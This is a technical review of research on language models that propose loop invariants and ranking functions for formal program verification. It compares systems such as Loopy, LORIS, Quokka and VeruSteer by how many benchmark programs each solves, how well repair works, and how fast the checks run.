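A pool of n statements has 2ⁿ subsets, which is usually too many to try. Loopy uses Houdini, an algorithm from 2001 that needs at most n checks. In each round, Houdini assumes that every statement in the pool is true at the start of a pass through the loop. It removes the statements that fail on entry to the loop or are not preserved by the pass, then checks the smaller pool. This is safe because a statement that fails when the whole pool is assumed would also fail if fewer statements were assumed. When no more statements fail, Houdini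 succeeds if the remaining ones imply the postcondition.

The paper includes a loop that counts down:

```
x = n, y = 0, and n is at least 0
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = y + 1
```

The task is to prove that y = n at the end. Suppose one answer consists of "x + y = n" and "y = 0", and another of "x ≥ 0" and "y ≤ 1" (these answers are invented). Neither passes on its own, but Houdini finds a proof in the combined pool:

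| Statement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = n | kept | kept | kept |
| x ≥ 0 | kept | kept | kept |
| y = 0 | removed | | |
| y ≤ 1 | kept | removed | |

The first pass through the loop makes y = 0 false, so Houdini removes it. Houdini keeps y ≤ 1 in the first round only because it is still assuming y = 0, and if y is 0 before a pass, it is 1 afterwards. Without that assumption, y could go from 1 to 2, so Houdini removes y ≤ 1 next. The two remaining statements are enough to show that y = n when the loop ends. At that point, x is at most 0 because the test has failed and at least 0 because of the invariant, so x = 0 and y = n.

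If Houdini fails, Loopy sends the model's statements back to it with the verifier's errors and asks for a corrected list. In one program, a variable y had no starting value, and GPT-4's statements about it were true only after the first pass through the loop. On the fourth repair, the model added "or x = 1", which covers the state before the loop starts, and the proof succeeded.

Kamath and colleagues tested Loopy on 469 programs with one loop each. They used a basic prompt that only asked for loop invariants and a longer one that also explained what invariants are and gave general hints, such as stating each variable's smallest and largest values.

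| GPT-4 with up to 15 answers per program | Programs solved |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 237 |
| Longer prompt | 293 |
| Longer prompt and Houdini | 383 |
| Longer prompt, Houdini and repair | 398 |

Houdini made the largest difference. For 90 programs, GPT-4 had found every necessary statement but had never put them all in one list without mistakes. But Houdini can only remove statements, so it cannot join two of them with "or". Of the 71 programs that remained unsolved, 44 needed an invariant containing "or".

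Ultimate Automizer, a symbolic tool with no language model, solved 430 of the same programs, more than Loopy. But Loopy solved 31 that Ultimate Automizer could not, so together they solved 461. The language model helped much more on programs with arrays or pointers, where Loopy solved 127 of 169 and Ultimate Automizer solved only 12 (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024, *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*).

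In that 2024 paper, Loopy also generates "ranking functions", which are unrelated to ranking candidates. A ranking function is a whole-number expression that never falls below 0 and gets smaller with every pass, which proves that the loop ends. In the countdown loop, x is a ranking function.

The Loopy paper calls iRank "orthogonal and complementary" to its own work, because a ranker could select which candidates to check. A ranker could help in the first stage, where Loopy checks answers one at a time, although with 15 answers it can save at most 14 checks. It would be less useful for Houdini, which checks the whole pool at once, so the order doesn't matter. Using iRank to choose the pool could even do harm, because it would tend to leave out half-right statements. A ranker for Houdini would have to learn which statements can be part of a proof, which would require different training labels.

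### How well do models repair their mistakes?

Loopy verified 15 more programs with repair than without it, using no more attempts. With repair, the model gave eight fresh answers and up to seven corrections, compared with 15 fresh answers without it.

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) found that repair usually fails. The study used 210 problems drawn at random from the 429 in iRank's benchmark that have a known invariant. Its strongest model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was a year and a half old when the study appeared in November 2025.

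GPT-4o tried to repair its first two wrong candidates for each problem. It repaired 6% of the 420 candidates when the prompt named the condition that had failed, and 16% when the prompt also gave the variable values from the counterexample. In one case, the counterexample had n = −1, and the model changed the invariant to handle that value. The new version failed at n = −2, so the model changed it again to handle that value, and after several more rounds it returned to an invariant that the verifier had already rejected.

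These results are consistent with Loopy's. The 16% is a share of wrong candidates, whereas Loopy's 15 is a count of whole programs. Loopy could try up to seven repairs on each program and pruned the result with Houdini every time, so repair could solve some additional programs even if it rarely worked on any one attempt. Unlike Kamath and colleagues, Akhond and colleagues did not test whether the same number of fresh attempts would have done better.

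Better prompts helped more than repair. With 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4o solved 40% with a plain prompt, 49% with instructions, and 76% when the prompt included two similar problems with their solutions. Combining instructions and examples gave 78%, the highest result in the study, but that figure excludes more than half of the prompts because they exceeded the model's length limit.

Examples also reduced the number of attempts needed. Ten attempts with examples solved 61% of the problems, while 50 attempts with the plain prompt solved 40%. Like a ranker, the examples reduced the number of wrong candidates that reached the verifier. But the examples came from the same collection as the test problems. In the paper's illustration of a good match, the two problems have the same precondition and loop, and nearly identical postconditions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying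 a known solution. The pair also confirms the suspicion that iRank's benchmark contains near-identical problems.

### Finding the faulty step

A counterexample shows that an invariant is wrong, but not which mistake led the model to generate it. In May 2026, Li and colleagues published LORIS, a system that looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning. LORIS takes one condition that the verifier could not prove and prompts the model to prove it in numbered steps. A separate session of the model translates each step into a logical implication, which Z3 checks. LORIS then reports to the model which step was wrong and why.

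Their example is the loop for which ChatGPT-4o omitted the upper bound on the counter. The loop runs m times, with a counter j that starts at 1, and each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The goal is to prove that a ends between −m and m. When the prompt included only the feedback that the invariants were too weak, the model replaced a correct statement with the postcondition, which the loop does not preserve. When LORIS prompted it for a proof, the model wrote that j = m + 1 when the loop ends. Only j > m followed at that point, so Z3 rejected the step. Given this feedback, the model added the missing bound, j ≤ m + 1.

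Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs, some of them from Loopy's collection. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 programs at least once, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Two earlier systems that return counterexamples to the model, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409. Clause2Inv was faster, averaging 12 seconds per success compared with 56 for LORIS.

The feedback clearly has some effect, because for 140 of the 445 programs, none of the five initial answers was correct. More fresh attempts might also have solved some of these, but Li and colleagues do not report testing this. The rival systems also assemble their invariants differently from LORIS, so feedback alone may not explain the gap between them.

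Translating the steps into logic also introduces errors. The researchers checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. A bad translation can mislead the model, though Frama-C still checks the final invariant. LORIS also does little for a model that misunderstands the whole program. In one failure, GPT-4.1 kept adjusting its invariant to allow for a branch that the program can never reach.

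### Training on damaged invariants

The verifier's answers can also improve the model before anyone uses it. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, trained small language models that run on an ordinary computer, partly because companies withdraw their models. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in 2026, so nobody can now repeat early experiments like those with Loopy.

The training data came from 1,600 Dafny programs with correct invariants, which were damaged using 26 kinds of edit, such as deleting part of an invariant or changing "≤" to "<". When Dafny could not verify a damaged program, the program and the error message became a training example, with the original invariant as the right answer. The models learn from these examples to write the correction, whereas iRank learned to give failures low scores.

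The tests used 472 other Dafny programs with their loop invariants removed. Before training, Google's Gemma-4-E4B got 8.1% of them to verify in one attempt. After training, the best version reached 50.8%, or 53.6% with up to five attempts and Dafny's error messages between attempts. A second small model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 9.3% to 53.6% in one attempt.

Most of this improvement does not depend on the damaged invariants. The best version of Gemma also trained on examples in which the invariant was simply missing, and those examples alone brought it to 44.3%. Adding the damaged ones to the same training setup raised this to 48.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With five attempts the difference was significant (50.4% against 45.6%), but the combined training was also about seven times as long. (The best version reached 50.8% because the researchers let training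 adjust more of the model.)

Repair also helped less after training. Error messages and further attempts added 8.4 percentage points for the original Gemma, but only 0.8 to 3.1 for the trained models. Although the training examples imitate repair, the models' first answers improved most.

### Do stronger models need all this?

In *Quokka*, first released in September 2025 and since revised, Wei, Sun and colleagues question whether faulty invariants are worth rescuing. They argue that pruning and repair made sense for weaker models but that a simpler design now works better.

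In Quokka, the model proposes one statement about one loop. Ultimate Automizer then checks in parallel whether the statement is always true at that point and whether the program's final assertion holds assuming the statement is true. If both checks succeed, they prove the assertion. For example, to show that x never ends at 700, it is enough to prove that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, because 700 is divisible by 7. The statement doesn't have to pass the preservation check on its own, since Ultimate Automizer can find supporting invariants itself.

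The test set has 866 programs, which average 52 lines, about twice the length of Loopy's programs. Ultimate Automizer could verify the statements written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in 342 programs, and those written by GPT-5.2 in 710.

Few of these successes were new, because Ultimate Automizer could already solve most of the programs alone. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, the models added between 5 programs (Llama-3.1-8B) and 21 (GPT-5.2). With 500 seconds, no model added more than one. Taking the best of eight statements from GPT-5.2 raised the gains to 25 programs at 60 seconds and 3 at 500. So on this test set, language models mainly made proofs faster. But Quokka also solved 24 programs from a separate set of hard ones, none of which Ultimate Automizer could solve in ten minutes.

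The evidence against elaborate repair is stronger for speed than for the number of programs eventually solved. Within 60 seconds, Loopy added no programs to those Ultimate Automizer could solve, while Quokka added 25. Within 500 seconds, Loopy added 2 and Quokka added 3. Wei and colleagues upgraded two other rivals to GPT-5.2 but list no upgraded version of Loopy, so some of the difference between Loopy and Quokka may come from the model.

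### What is left for a ranker?

Parallel checking removes one reason to rank. If a system checks eight candidates at once, the user waits only for the first success, so the order of those eight doesn't matter. Ranking is also less necessary with stronger models, because they need fewer attempts. In the iRank study, gpt-3.5-turbo needed an average of 190 candidates for each problem it solved, whereas in the LORIS experiment GPT-4.1's first answer was correct in 55% of all runs.

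But each check can now take far longer. A check that uses all of Quokka's 60 seconds takes as long as about 1,500 of the Z3 calls in the iRank experiment. Wei and colleagues also found no further gain from checking more than eight candidates in parallel, because the checks began to compete for memory and processing power. A ranker could choose the best eight out of 50, for instance. Wei and colleagues cite iRank but did not try this.

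Unlike iRank, such a ranker would have to predict which statements help the verifier. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a check ran out of time and found only 7 incorrect statements. In 19 cases the model had just repeated the final assertion, and in 9 it had offered something trivial, such as a simple bound. These statements may well be true, but they don't make the proof easier.

*VeruSteer* (October 2026) uses ranking to decide which type of error to repair next when a Rust program fails to verify in Verus. The verifier often reports several errors, and AutoVerus, a repair system that Lahiri co-authored, and its successor VeruSAGE choose which type to work on from a fixed priority list. VeruSteer replaces that list with a small trained network. Like iRank, which the paper cites, the network works on top of a fixed embedding model and learns from the verifier's results.

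The order of repairs can decide whether a proof succeeds. One program in the paper adds up the numbers from 1 to n. Verus reported that a loop invariant might fail and that the sum might become too large for its variable. The fixed list put the second problem first, and five rounds of repair failed to produce a proof. Starting with the invariant produced a complete proof in five rounds.

To collect training data, the researchers tried every reported error type wherever there was a choice, for up to five rounds. This produced a tree of possible repairs for each starting program. The network learned to prefer paths that ended in a proof, then shorter paths, then those that made more progress. In use, it takes the program, the error messages and the earlier choices as input, and selects the next error type without extra calls to the verifier or the repair model.

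On 1,270 test trees, VeruSteer raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194, gaining 12 and losing 3. These figures come from following its choices through stored trees, and live repairs could turn out differently. In a separate test on VeruSAGE's trees, the fixed order missed 11 proofs. The network found 9 of them with error messages in its input and 5 without. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the verifier's explanations contain information a ranker can use.

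The gain was small partly because the fixed order failed while another recorded order succeeded in only 15 of the 1,270 trees. A perfect ranker would therefore have found proofs in only 200 trees. In the other 1,070, no recorded order produced a proof within five rounds, so only better repairs or more attempts could have helped.
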